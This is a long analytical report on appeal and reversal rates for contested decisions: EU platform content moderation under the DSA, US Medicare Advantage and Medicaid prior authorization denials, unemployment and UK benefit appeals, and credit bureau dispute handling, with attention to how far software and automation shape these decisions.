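Platforms reversed 30% of appealed decisions in the DSA's first two years, an average of very different rates. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the platforms' standardised reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms wholly or partly reversed 39.1% of the contested decisions. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many it upheld.

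TikTok, Facebook and Instagram reversed between 30% and 46% of the decisions that users contested, while YouTube reversed 9.6% and Snapchat 11.8%. Online shops had much higher rates, with 67.1% at Amazon, 90.3% at Google Shopping and 93.5% at SHEIN. These differences probably don't reflect accuracy alone. Facebook's Marketplace also deals in product listings, but its rate in the previous half-year was 8.2%. Perhaps shops tend to block a listing until the seller supplies a missing certificate, then count restoring it as a reversal.

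The overturn rate also hides how often people complain. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, took from the same set of reports the number of actions that each platform had taken on its own initiative to enforce its rules. Dividing the complaints and reversals by these totals gives a rough comparison:

| | Own-initiative actions | Complaints decided | Complaints per 100 actions | Overturn rate | Reversals per 100 actions |
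|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46.2% | 2.8 |
| YouTube (with ads) | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 9.6% | 0.9 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 11.8% | 0.1 |

Some of the complaints may concern other actions, such as removals after a user's report, so these appeal rates and reversal shares are approximate. Still, YouTube and Snapchat had similar overturn rates, but YouTube reversed about eleven times as many decisions per action as Snapchat.

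TikTok has since published its report for the first half of 2026. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

### Users who complain too much

The DSA lets a platform temporarily stop processing complaints from someone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones and has already received a warning. Platforms reported 1,654,304 of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of them, more than one for every five complaints it decided. Meta reported none for Facebook in the first half of the year. The same rule applies to people who submit unfounded reports of illegal content, but platforms used it against them only 438 times.

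Spammers may be using software to contest every removal on YouTube. If so, the suspensions are reasonable, and the spammers' hopeless complaints would help explain why YouTube reverses so few decisions. A more worrying possibility is that YouTube treats repeated losses as abuse, which would leave people who had lost several complaints unable to challenge the next removal, even if it was wrong. The totals are consistent with either explanation. An auditor could find out which is right by reading the complaints of a random sample of suspended users.

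### How reliable the records are

The figures in this section come from the platforms, and outsiders can check only some of them. In one such check, Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million statements of reasons those platforms had sent to the Transparency Database. The two sources should describe the same decisions.

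For Facebook, the two counts nearly match. Its report lists 171.8 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, and the database has 183.9 million. For user content on YouTube, the report lists 30 million and the database has about 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million and submitted 150,000. X reported 20.9 million but submitted none, because it sends the database only statements about illegal content. X also marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, yet reported acting on the content the day it was posted. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible.

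Separate teams at some companies may prepare the figures for the database and the report. X received the lowest possible score for its database entries, but its report tied with Facebook's and Instagram's for the best score.

Meta's reports conflict with the database on automation, which is the most serious problem for studying automated decisions. Meta attributes most removals to automation in its reports, but Facebook and Instagram classified no decisions in the database as fully automated. Meta might mean that software removed the content under rules written by humans, or that a human was involved at some stage, but the records don't show which.

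The standardised reports must also include three measures of performance. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were correct, recall is the share of rule-breaking content that it caught, and accuracy is the share of all its judgements that were right. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Accuracy can be close to 100% even when the software misses half of the rule-breaking content, because nearly all posts are harmless. Precision is the relevant measure for wrongful removals. Facebook's 96% is close to 100% minus the earlier overturn rate of 4.1%, so Meta may have calculated it from restorations too.

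YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, and the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Some platforms broke their results down by country rather than by language, as the template specified. Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

Platforms sometimes correct their reports. Snap, for example, replaced its February 2026 report with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April. The Commission discussed the database and the reports with the largest platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, at its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks on every file before publication, which should catch wrong codes and missing fields but would not show whether a platform had counted its reversals correctly.

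### External review and default decisions

Users rarely take a complaint beyond the platform's own review. In the second half of 2025, they submitted 14,989 out-of-court disputes about all the very large platforms, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that 85.5% of the 7,770 decided disputes went against the platform. Taken at face value, this rate would suggest that internal review misses many errors.

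The records of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, suggest another explanation. When the centre receives an eligible dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision, which rules for the user without judging the case. If the disputed post is still online, staff can use the link to view it themselves. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 10,200 decisions. The centre upheld the platform's decision 1,193 times and overturned it 1,714 times after seeing the content. The remaining 7,378 decisions, or 72%, were defaults.

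The same record can therefore produce several headline figures. If defaults count, 88% of the decisions went against the platforms. If they do not, the figure is 59%. Even the 59% consists mostly of disputes about posts that platforms had left up:

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
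| Platform removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Campaign groups brought many of the disputes in the first row. For example, the Slovak association digiQ submitted disputes about hate speech against Roma and other minorities, and the centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases the centre could review. The overturn rate for removed content and suspended accounts combined was just under half.

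The 85.5% in the blog post almost certainly includes defaults. The post doesn't mention them, but if the platforms had lost 59% of the cases in which a dispute body saw the content, defaults would have to make up about 65% of all decisions to reach 85.5%, which is not far from the 72% at Appeals Centre Europe. The European Commission gives a much lower figure for the first half of 2025, when dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed cases.

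YouTube has objected to the centre's findings on similar grounds. Black Belt News Network reported that the company "strongly" disputed the centre's first report because the centre had not reviewed all the content. That is a fair objection to treating a default as proof of an error, but the centre couldn't review the content because it had received none from YouTube. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the centre had been able to decide only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes by the end of August 2025.

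Content is missing most often in disputes about account suspensions. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post that led to the suspension, or send only the user's profile text, which is of little use. The 35% overturn rate for suspensions therefore comes from the few cases that platforms were able and willing to document.

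Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026, which overlaps with the earlier report by six months. The centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59% in the earlier report. Platforms may have got worse, but the mix of cases also changed. Fraud and scams were the largest category of eligible disputes from April to September 2026, and the centre ruled against the platform in 80% of its first 45 decisions about scams that platforms had left up. Meta had improved somewhat in sharing content about suspended accounts, but Google had sent only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested.

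Winning may not change anything for the user, because platforms can ignore the rulings. Meta received 491 out-of-court decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025, 295 of them against it, and reported implementing the decisions in 32% of disputes. The centre often doesn't learn what happened after it ruled. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought it more than 1,000 disputes. It ruled against the platform in 68% of them, but knows of only a handful in which the platform then removed the post.

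## Insurer and benefit agency records: denied care and denied benefits

US health insurers reverse a much larger share of contested decisions than most social media platforms do. Their longest public record covers Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans now insure more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. They report their prior authorization decisions to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the health policy research organisation KFF publishes analyses of the reports.

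### Medicare Advantage since 2019

In 2024 the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. The reversal share was therefore 9.3%. An earlier KFF analysis has the rates for 2019 to 2022, and the KFF edition for 2023 fills the remaining gap:

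| | Requests denied | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 81.6% | 6.1% |
| 2020 | 5.6% | 10.2% | 81.4% | 8.3% |
| 2021 | 5.8% | 10.6% | 81.3% | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% | 8.2% |
| 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

The appeal rate rose by about half over these years, but the overturn rate hardly changed. If patients had already been appealing all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped. So many of the denials that nobody appealed in 2019 could probably have been overturned. This isn't certain, because insurers also denied a larger share of requests in 2024, and the additional denials may have been less justified.

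Nobody appealed about 3.6 million of the denials in 2024, so the appeal record shows almost nothing about the overall error rate. Experts who re-examined a sample of denials for a federal inspector general's report found that insurers had made 13% of their prior authorization denials in error, according to the physical therapists' association APTA (2022).

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has a very different record. In 2022 patients or providers appealed 6.4% of its prior authorization denials and won 28.7% of those appeals, so 1.8% of all denials were reversed. The comparison is imperfect because traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services, many of them prone to overuse. The rates also vary by service. Patients or providers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of denials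 for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, but won 63.9% of those appeals.

### Differences between insurers

Insurers with very different denial rates can refuse similar amounts of care, because some receive more requests per member. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance denied only 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three. Both therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 members, as did Humana. Centene had many requests and a high denial rate, so it denied about 36 per 100 members.

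Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, and overturn rates from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements informally or be reluctant to contest a decision by their own organisation. Some differences may come from how insurers report their data. In 2022 Cigna's appeal rate appeared to be 50.4%, more than three times any other insurer's, and KFF thought insurers might have interpreted the reporting rules differently.

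### Percentages without counts

A 2024 federal regulation extended public reporting to most of the insurance programmes that CMS oversees. Insurers had to post their 2025 figures on their websites by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers in three markets: Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care (private plans that states pay to cover people on low incomes) and the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The figures below are for non-urgent requests.

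| | Requests denied | Overturn rate | Lowest insurer | Highest insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Kaiser, 40% | Centene, over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | CVS, 22% | UnitedHealth, 81% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% | Health Care Service Corporation, 16% | Centene, 54% |

Much of the drop in the Medicare Advantage figure, from 80.7% the year before to 67%, could come from the method. KFF weighted the 2025 rates by each insurer's membership because it did not have the number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One reverses 950 of 1,000 appealed denials and the other reverses 40 of 100. Together they reverse 90%, but the average weighted by membership is 67.5%. The new figures also leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. CMS guidance that seems to date from early 2026 tells insurers to combine internal and external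 appeals, and some may not have done so.

The number of appeals is missing because the regulation requires only percentages. An insurer that reports an overturn rate of 0% does not have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none. For example, Cigna's CMS disclosure report for its Marketplace plans lists a denial rate of 27% for standard requests and an overturn rate of 35%, but these figures are not enough to calculate an appeal rate or a reversal share.

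Some insurers published counts of denials and appeal outcomes. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests, 152 appeals and 147 reversals. Although 97% of appeals succeeded, only 6.2% of denials were appealed, so 6.0% of all denials were reversed.

CMS published a new template in July 2026 that describes the counts as "expected", although insurers still don't have to provide them. A rule it proposed in 2026 would require the counts and standardise the denominators. It would not require separate figures for each type of service, so a high overturn rate for scans could still go unnoticed in the average.

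### Automatic outside review

When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, it must send the file to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. In Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace, no outside medical review happens automatically.

*High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), compared Medicare Advantage with Medicaid using 2019 data. Medicare Advantage plans reversed 82% of the denials that patients appealed, while Medicaid insurers reversed 36%. The inspector general suggested that automatic outside review of the denials that Medicare Advantage plans uphold may help to explain their higher rate. The prospect of this review might create a "sentinel effect", in which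 plans scrutinise their own denials more closely.

Few Medicaid patients took a denial to a reviewer outside the insurer. The insurers in the study denied about 2.2 million requests, and patients appealed 11% of the denials, or roughly 240,000. Insurers fully upheld about 155,000 of these. Every state must then offer a hearing, but patients requested one for only 2% of the upheld denials, or about 3,100. Hearing officers reversed 38% of those, or around 1,200. Fourteen of the 37 states also offered an external medical review, which patients used for 5% of upheld denials and won 46% of the time.

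Comparing the same company across markets gives the sentinel explanation some support. In 2025, Centene reversed over 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but 54% in the Marketplace and less than half in Medicaid. UnitedHealth is a counterexample, since it reversed 81% in Medicaid with no automatic review. Patients and services also differ between markets, and these figures can't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the rules.

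The rule could also raise the overturn rate without making review more careful. CMS's star ratings for Medicare Advantage plans count how often the independent reviewer upholds a plan's denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed, because losing before the independent reviewer would hurt their ratings. Such an insurer would have a high overturn rate and an excellent record with the reviewer, and would still save money on patients who never appealed.

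That reviewer rarely disagrees with the plans. It received 165,000 cases in 2022 and overturned 3% of them, down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. HHS OIG puts the 2019 rate at 9%. Both rates are much lower than the rate where patients must request the outside review themselves. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a study of 51,236 cases in California, New York, Washington and Oregon, in which reviewers overturned 46% of denials between 2019 and 2023.

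This gap is probably largely a selection effect. Automatic forwarding sends the reviewer every denial the plan upheld, including hopeless cases, after the plan has conceded most of the appeals. Under a voluntary system, only patients willing to keep appealing reach the reviewer, and many of them presumably have good cases. The 3% overturn rate is therefore not evidence that Medicare Advantage plans make better first decisions than insurers that lose 46% of their external reviews.

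Internal and external reviewers can also overturn decisions at nearly the same rate. The State of Indiana's *Grievance and Appeal Statistics* for 2025 list 691 reversals and 916 upheld decisions in insurers' internal appeals, and 70 reversals and 91 upheld decisions in external ones, an overturn rate of 43% for each. In 2023 the internal rate was 42% and the external rate was 13%, but 41 companies reported that year and 27 in 2025, so the change may partly reflect which companies reported. In New York, the share of denials overturned on appeal rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to a study covered by Healthcare Dive. Better-chosen appeals could account for some of that rise.

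HHS OIG recommended in 2023 that CMS require automatic external review in Medicaid managed care. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

### Denied nursing and rehabilitation stays

The inspector general published two further reports in June 2026 on patients whose doctors wanted to move them from a hospital to another facility. Both examine requests made in June 2024 to 19 insurers, which together had 86% of Medicare Advantage members. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. The companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of care that cost more.

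| Type of facility | Requests denied | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The 95% figure attracted most of the attention, but the share of all denials that were reversed differed much less between facility types than the share of appeals that succeeded. Patients refused a nursing facility appealed half as often as those refused a long-term care hospital, but won a far larger share of their appeals. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

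These figures also make it less likely that automatic outside review alone produces high overturn rates. The same insurers faced the same rule for all three kinds of care, yet reversed 95% of appealed denials for one and 36% for another. Perhaps they reverse denials more readily when less money is at stake. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023, compared with $43,000 for a long-term care hospital.

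Insurers reversed 95% of the nursing-facility denials that were appealed. Healthcare Dive attributes this high rate largely to UnitedHealth, which handled 42% of the appeals and reversed 99.7% of its denials. But the other insurers must have reversed about 92% of theirs to produce the overall rate, so high reversal rates aren't unique to UnitedHealth.

Appeals take time even when the patient wins. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that people who appealed a denial of nursing-facility care waited around six days for a decision, and that 17% waited ten days or more. Many would have spent those days in the hospital, with their rehabilitation on hold.

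### The missing-documents explanation

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored the reasons for the denials. Insurers deny some requests for administrative reasons, such as missing documents or a provider outside the plan's network. AHIP also said that reversals often happen because a doctor's office supplies information missing from the first request (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). The inspector general's investigators acknowledged that they could not tell from their data which denials were inappropriate.

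Missing documents could well explain many reversals, but they do not easily explain the differences between insurers. For inpatient rehabilitation, overturn rates ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Hospitals deal with several insurers and presumably send them equally complete files. But the insurers might require different documents, or some might ask for missing documents before deciding while others deny the request first.

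The insurers could settle much of this by recording why they reversed each denial. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that regulators should require such an explanation. It would show whether the denial was wrong from the start or was reversed because of a billing-code error or a change in the patient's condition. CMS's current figures include only the outcome.

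### Winning the same appeal repeatedly

After approving a nursing facility stay, a Medicare Advantage plan can issue a notice ending coverage, which the patient can appeal directly to an outside reviewer. Lipschutz's *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* summarises a study of these notices by Acentra Health, the reviewer for 29 states. Between May 2024 and April 2025, 93% of Acentra's nursing-facility appeals came from Medicare Advantage members, who made up about 52% of Medicare beneficiaries in those states.

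Plans repeated 27% of the notices during the same stay. One patient received 12 notices after winning previous appeals. Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77% of the repeat appeals, compared with 3% for the independent reviewer of denials that plans had already upheld. The rate may be higher partly because these appeals come straight from the patient, before the plan can concede the strong ones. Many of these patients had also won before, and their condition may not have changed since.

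Lipschutz, of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, describes an 82-year-old client with a broken leg who appealed six termination notices in about six weeks. She spent an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals and left the facility after the last denial. The appeal record of a patient like her could include several wins and no sign that she gave up. Since January 2025, CMS has told plans that if they lose an appeal and issue another notice, they must explain what has changed in the patient's condition. Lipschutz doubts that plans take this seriously enough.

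### Software in prior authorization

Insurers' public figures do not separate denials made by software from those made by people, but evidence suggests that software affects denial rates. Healthcare Dive cites a 2024 Senate report that found denial rates rose steeply at the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers after they began using algorithmic tools. Patients have sued two of them, UnitedHealth and Humana, over the technology.

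A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, processed half of all the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The Medicare Rights Center, citing the news outlet STAT, says that naviHealth uses AI to assess care needs. But the inspector general compared companies rather than the tools they used, so naviHealth's staff, instructions and mix of patients could also account for the difference. According to APTA, experts who examined denials for the inspector general's 2022 report traced errors to both manual and computerised review.

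Large insurers answered non-urgent requests in a median of about one day in 2025. KFF attributes this speed partly to AI and electronic systems. Cigna's Marketplace plans reported a median of zero days but an average of almost four. This pattern would fit software answering most requests at once and people taking much longer over the rest. Software may mostly issue approvals while employees decide the denials, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

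A bill in Congress might provide the missing numbers. The 2025 version of the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, according to KFF. A House committee approved a 2026 version in July, according to Henry in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. Traditional Medicare began testing AI in January 2026 for selected services in six states. KFF calculated no overturn rate for traditional Medicare after 2022 because the CMS reports for 2023 and 2024 seem to mix prior authorization appeals with payment disputes.

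### Unemployment pay and UK benefits

People refused public benefits can usually get a hearing, which makes their appeals different from an insurer's second review of a file. In US unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal rules, a worker can appeal to a hearing officer and then usually to a board of review. Federal law requires an impartial hearing, but the officer often works for the same state agency that refused the claim. The first appeal therefore has features of both internal and external review.

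Employers can also appeal decisions on unemployment benefits, for instance when the state awards them to someone dismissed for misconduct. A published reversal rate that combines employers' and workers' appeals includes workers who lost benefits as well as workers who gained them. Only workers' appeals against refusals are comparable with patients' appeals. Software commonly checks whether a worker earned enough to qualify, while disputes about why someone left a job more often need a human decision. A total for all appeals covers both kinds of decision, so a rise in reversals would not show whether the software or the staff had got worse. The Department of Labor's sampled checks of denied claims are better evidence of error than reversal rates.

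In the UK, someone who is refused Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, must normally ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to an independent tribunal. The same applies to Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for that age group. The department has generally changed a smaller share of PIP decisions at reconsideration than tribunals have at hearings, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in Medicare Advantage. Claimants have won well over half of PIP tribunal hearings for years.

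The tribunal can question the claimant in person and accept new medical evidence, so it may reverse a decision based on information the department never had. Claimants also have to persist through reconsideration to reach the tribunal, which probably filters out many weak cases and some strong ones. The department can also change a decision in the claimant's favour after the appeal has begun. The appeal then usually lapses without a hearing and is not counted in the tribunal's overturn rate. This is much like a Medicare Advantage plan reversing its own denial before the independent reviewer sees the file.

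PIP has a high overturn rate even though software plays a fairly small part in its decisions, so a high rate isn't always due to software. A health professional assesses the claimant and an official makes the decision. Universal Credit is more automated, because a computer system calculates most monthly payments from the earnings that employers report to HMRC, the UK tax authority. People still decide questions such as whether a claimant is fit for work, so an overall overturn rate for Universal Credit covers both kinds of decision. Appeal statistics may also miss mistakes that an agency corrects outside the appeal system, such as many of HMRC's child benefit suspensions.

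## Credit and bank fraud records: refusals, disputed files and closed accounts

People in the US who are refused a loan can have mistakes in their credit files corrected, but the lender does not have to reconsider their applications. By contrast, an insurer that grants an appeal pays for the care it had refused. Most of the available credit figures therefore count disputes about data, and very few count appeals against refusals.

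### From the refusal to the corrected file

Suppose a lender's software refuses a man a car loan because his credit file shows an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender must give him its main reasons or tell him he can ask for them. It must also name the credit bureau that supplied the file, and he can then get a free copy. The three main bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each hold files on more than 200 million adults. They get most of their data from banks, card issuers and debt collectors, which the industry calls furnishers.

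The man can dispute the phone bill with the bureau, with the debt collector that reported it, or with both. The bureau has five business days to notify the collector and generally 30 days to finish what the law calls a reinvestigation. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

If the bureau deletes the bill, the man can apply again with a better file. The original refusal stands unless the lender chooses to reconsider it. A dispute also doesn't help an applicant whose file is accurate but whom the software misjudged.

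### How many people check and dispute their files

The fullest account of these steps is still *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The CFPB estimated that up to 44 million people a year obtained their files in 2010 and 2011, about 26 million through credit monitoring services and 15.9 million through the website for free annual reports. Only about 1 million got a file from a credit bureau after a lender had refused them or offered them worse terms because of their credit history. The number who checked after a refusal was probably higher, because some refused applicants would have seen their files through a monitoring service instead.

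In 2011 the bureaus received about 8 million dispute contacts, which led to between 32 and 38 million reinvestigations of individual items. Because a person who contacted all three bureaus counted three times, the CFPB could only estimate that between 1.3% and 3.9% of people with active credit had disputed an item that year.

Today's volumes are hard to compare with these. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) with the company, and Experian handles over a million a month, according to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) in its lawsuit against that bureau. Together that is more than 21 million a year. If these figures count contacts, disputes have risen greatly since 2011, but if they count disputed items, disputes may have fallen.

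People mostly dispute entries that count against them. In the 2012 figures, they disputed 0.17% of card accounts and 1.06% of debt collectors' entries each year, and collections accounted for almost 40% of all disputes. Debt collectors' data may well be worse, because records can get lost each time a debt is sold. But some people dispute debts they do owe, sometimes on the advice of credit repair companies, hoping the entry will be removed.

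In *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, Sandler (2021) used about five million anonymised files from one bureau to find out which consumers dispute their records. Furnishers must flag disputed accounts when they report them, and 0.5% of store cards and 2.1% of general credit cards opened from 2012 to 2019 had such a flag at some point. The files are quarterly snapshots, so they miss disputes that furnishers settled quickly. People with low credit scores were much more likely to have a flag, possibly because lenders refuse them more often and the refusal notices lead them to check their files.

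Flags were also more common in majority-Black neighbourhoods, where 2.8% of car loans had one, compared with 0.8% in majority-white neighbourhoods. Part of this gap remained after Sandler adjusted for age, credit score and local income. The data cannot show whether residents of these neighbourhoods had more errors, checked their files more often, or dealt with furnishers that used the flags more.

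On average, a disputed account had been on file for more than two years before the dispute flag appeared. The mistake may have entered the file after the account did, but in some cases several lenders must have relied on wrong data before anyone objected.

### How much error there was to find

The best benchmark is a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, completed in 2012. About 1,000 people from a nationally representative sample went through their reports from all three bureaus with an expert's help, then disputed any errors in the usual way. The results narrow at each step:

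- 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score.
- 20% disputed an error and had at least one report changed, as the FTC summary puts it.
- 13% saw their score change.
- 5% had errors whose correction would have moved them into a better score tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan.

These errors were still in the files when the study began, so ordinary disputes had not removed them. The share of people with a correctable error was at least five times the share who disputed anything in 2011. This comparison is rough because errors can build up over several years, while the dispute figure covers only one year.

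The study is closer to a random re-check than to an appeal record, since participants did not enter it by complaining. But the bureaus and furnishers still decided which disputes succeeded, so the study's count of corrected errors leaves out any entry they wrongly confirmed.

The industry paid for a similar study by the Policy & Economic Research Council, which found fewer serious errors. Corrections raised the credit score by 25 points or more in 0.93% of the reports that its 2,338 participants examined. These participants had no expert with them, and Sandler thinks differences in method probably reduced the number of disputes.

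Neither study measured wrongful refusals. A better score might not have changed the lender's decision. Some errors also help the borrower. Someone whose missed payments were recorded in a stranger's file has no reason to report it, and lenders may have approved loans because of such mistakes.

### A dispute reduced to a code

Bureaus and furnishers exchange most disputes through an online system called e-OSCAR, which the bureaus own. In 2011 the bureaus described each dispute with one or two codes from a list of 29, such as "Not his/hers" or "Disputes current balance". Explanatory text, limited to 255 characters, appeared on 26% of the forms. The bureaus generally did not pass on the documents people sent. They settled 15% of disputes themselves and forwarded the other 85% to furnishers.

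An employee of the furnisher typically compared the form with the company's records and chose a reply: accurate, modify, delete, or delete because of fraud. This works badly for the man with the wrong phone bill because the collector's records do contain an unpaid bill under his name. The collector confirms it, and the bureau leaves it in his file. The CFPB warned that furnishers were especially likely to confirm entries that a bureau had matched to the wrong person.

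The bureaus' trade association has supplied figures on outcomes for three periods:

| Result of dispute | 2002 | 2004 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher modified the entry | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Furnisher confirmed the entry | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Furnisher asked for deletion | 10.5% | 18% | 13% |
| Bureau acted because the furnisher missed the deadline | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| Furnisher asked for deletion because of fraud | not listed | not listed | 0.5% |

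The share of disputes that succeeded in the latest period could be almost anywhere between 17.5% and about 78%. The higher figure includes every dispute that led to a change, even if the change was only a modification. Many large furnishers automatically send the newest account data, such as an updated balance, whenever they receive a dispute, and this counts as a modification even if the furnisher rejected the person's complaint. The lower figure excludes all modifications.

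The FTC found that four out of five people who filed disputes had their reports modified, but this figure may have the same weakness. The change in credit scores is more informative because it shows whether a correction made any difference.

### What the regulator found at Equifax and alleges at Experian

By the time the CFPB examined Equifax, the company was attaching people's documents to the disputes it forwarded, but the CFPB found that it made little use of them itself. The process was "almost entirely automated". The furnisher replied with a two-digit code, and in the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the reply without any review, even when the person's documents contradicted it. Its staff did not look at most of the documents people uploaded online, which violated company policy. The CFPB concluded that these and other failures since 2017 had left wrong or incomplete information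 in files, harming millions of people. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings.

Equifax also presumed that a dispute was frivolous if the person had disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days and offered nothing new. The company had no effective way to tell whether its own failure to fix the error the first time was the reason people repeated their disputes. YouTube's suspensions of users who complain too often raise the same problem.

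The Experian case shows how coding can change the meaning of a dispute. Suppose a woman owes $5,000 and the lender accepts $3,000 as final settlement, but her file still shows the debt as unpaid. According to the CFPB, Experian's website tells her to choose "Account paid in full", which Experian then converts into a general code for disputes about an account's status or history. Experian's staff use a specific settlement code for disputes that arrive by phone or post. Because her online dispute gets the general code, the lender can't tell from the code that it concerns a settlement. Experian is contesting these allegations. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the court refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the two sides were still gathering evidence after a ruling in January 2026.

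If the CFPB is right about both companies, a "confirmed" result often means only that the entry in the furnisher's database has not changed. Bureaus may therefore uphold many wrong entries, so even a reliable count of successful disputes would understate the errors.

### Complaints about the dispute process

People who are unhappy with a bureau's answer can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and publishes the results. The CFPB doesn't decide who is right, so the process is closer to another internal review than to an external one.

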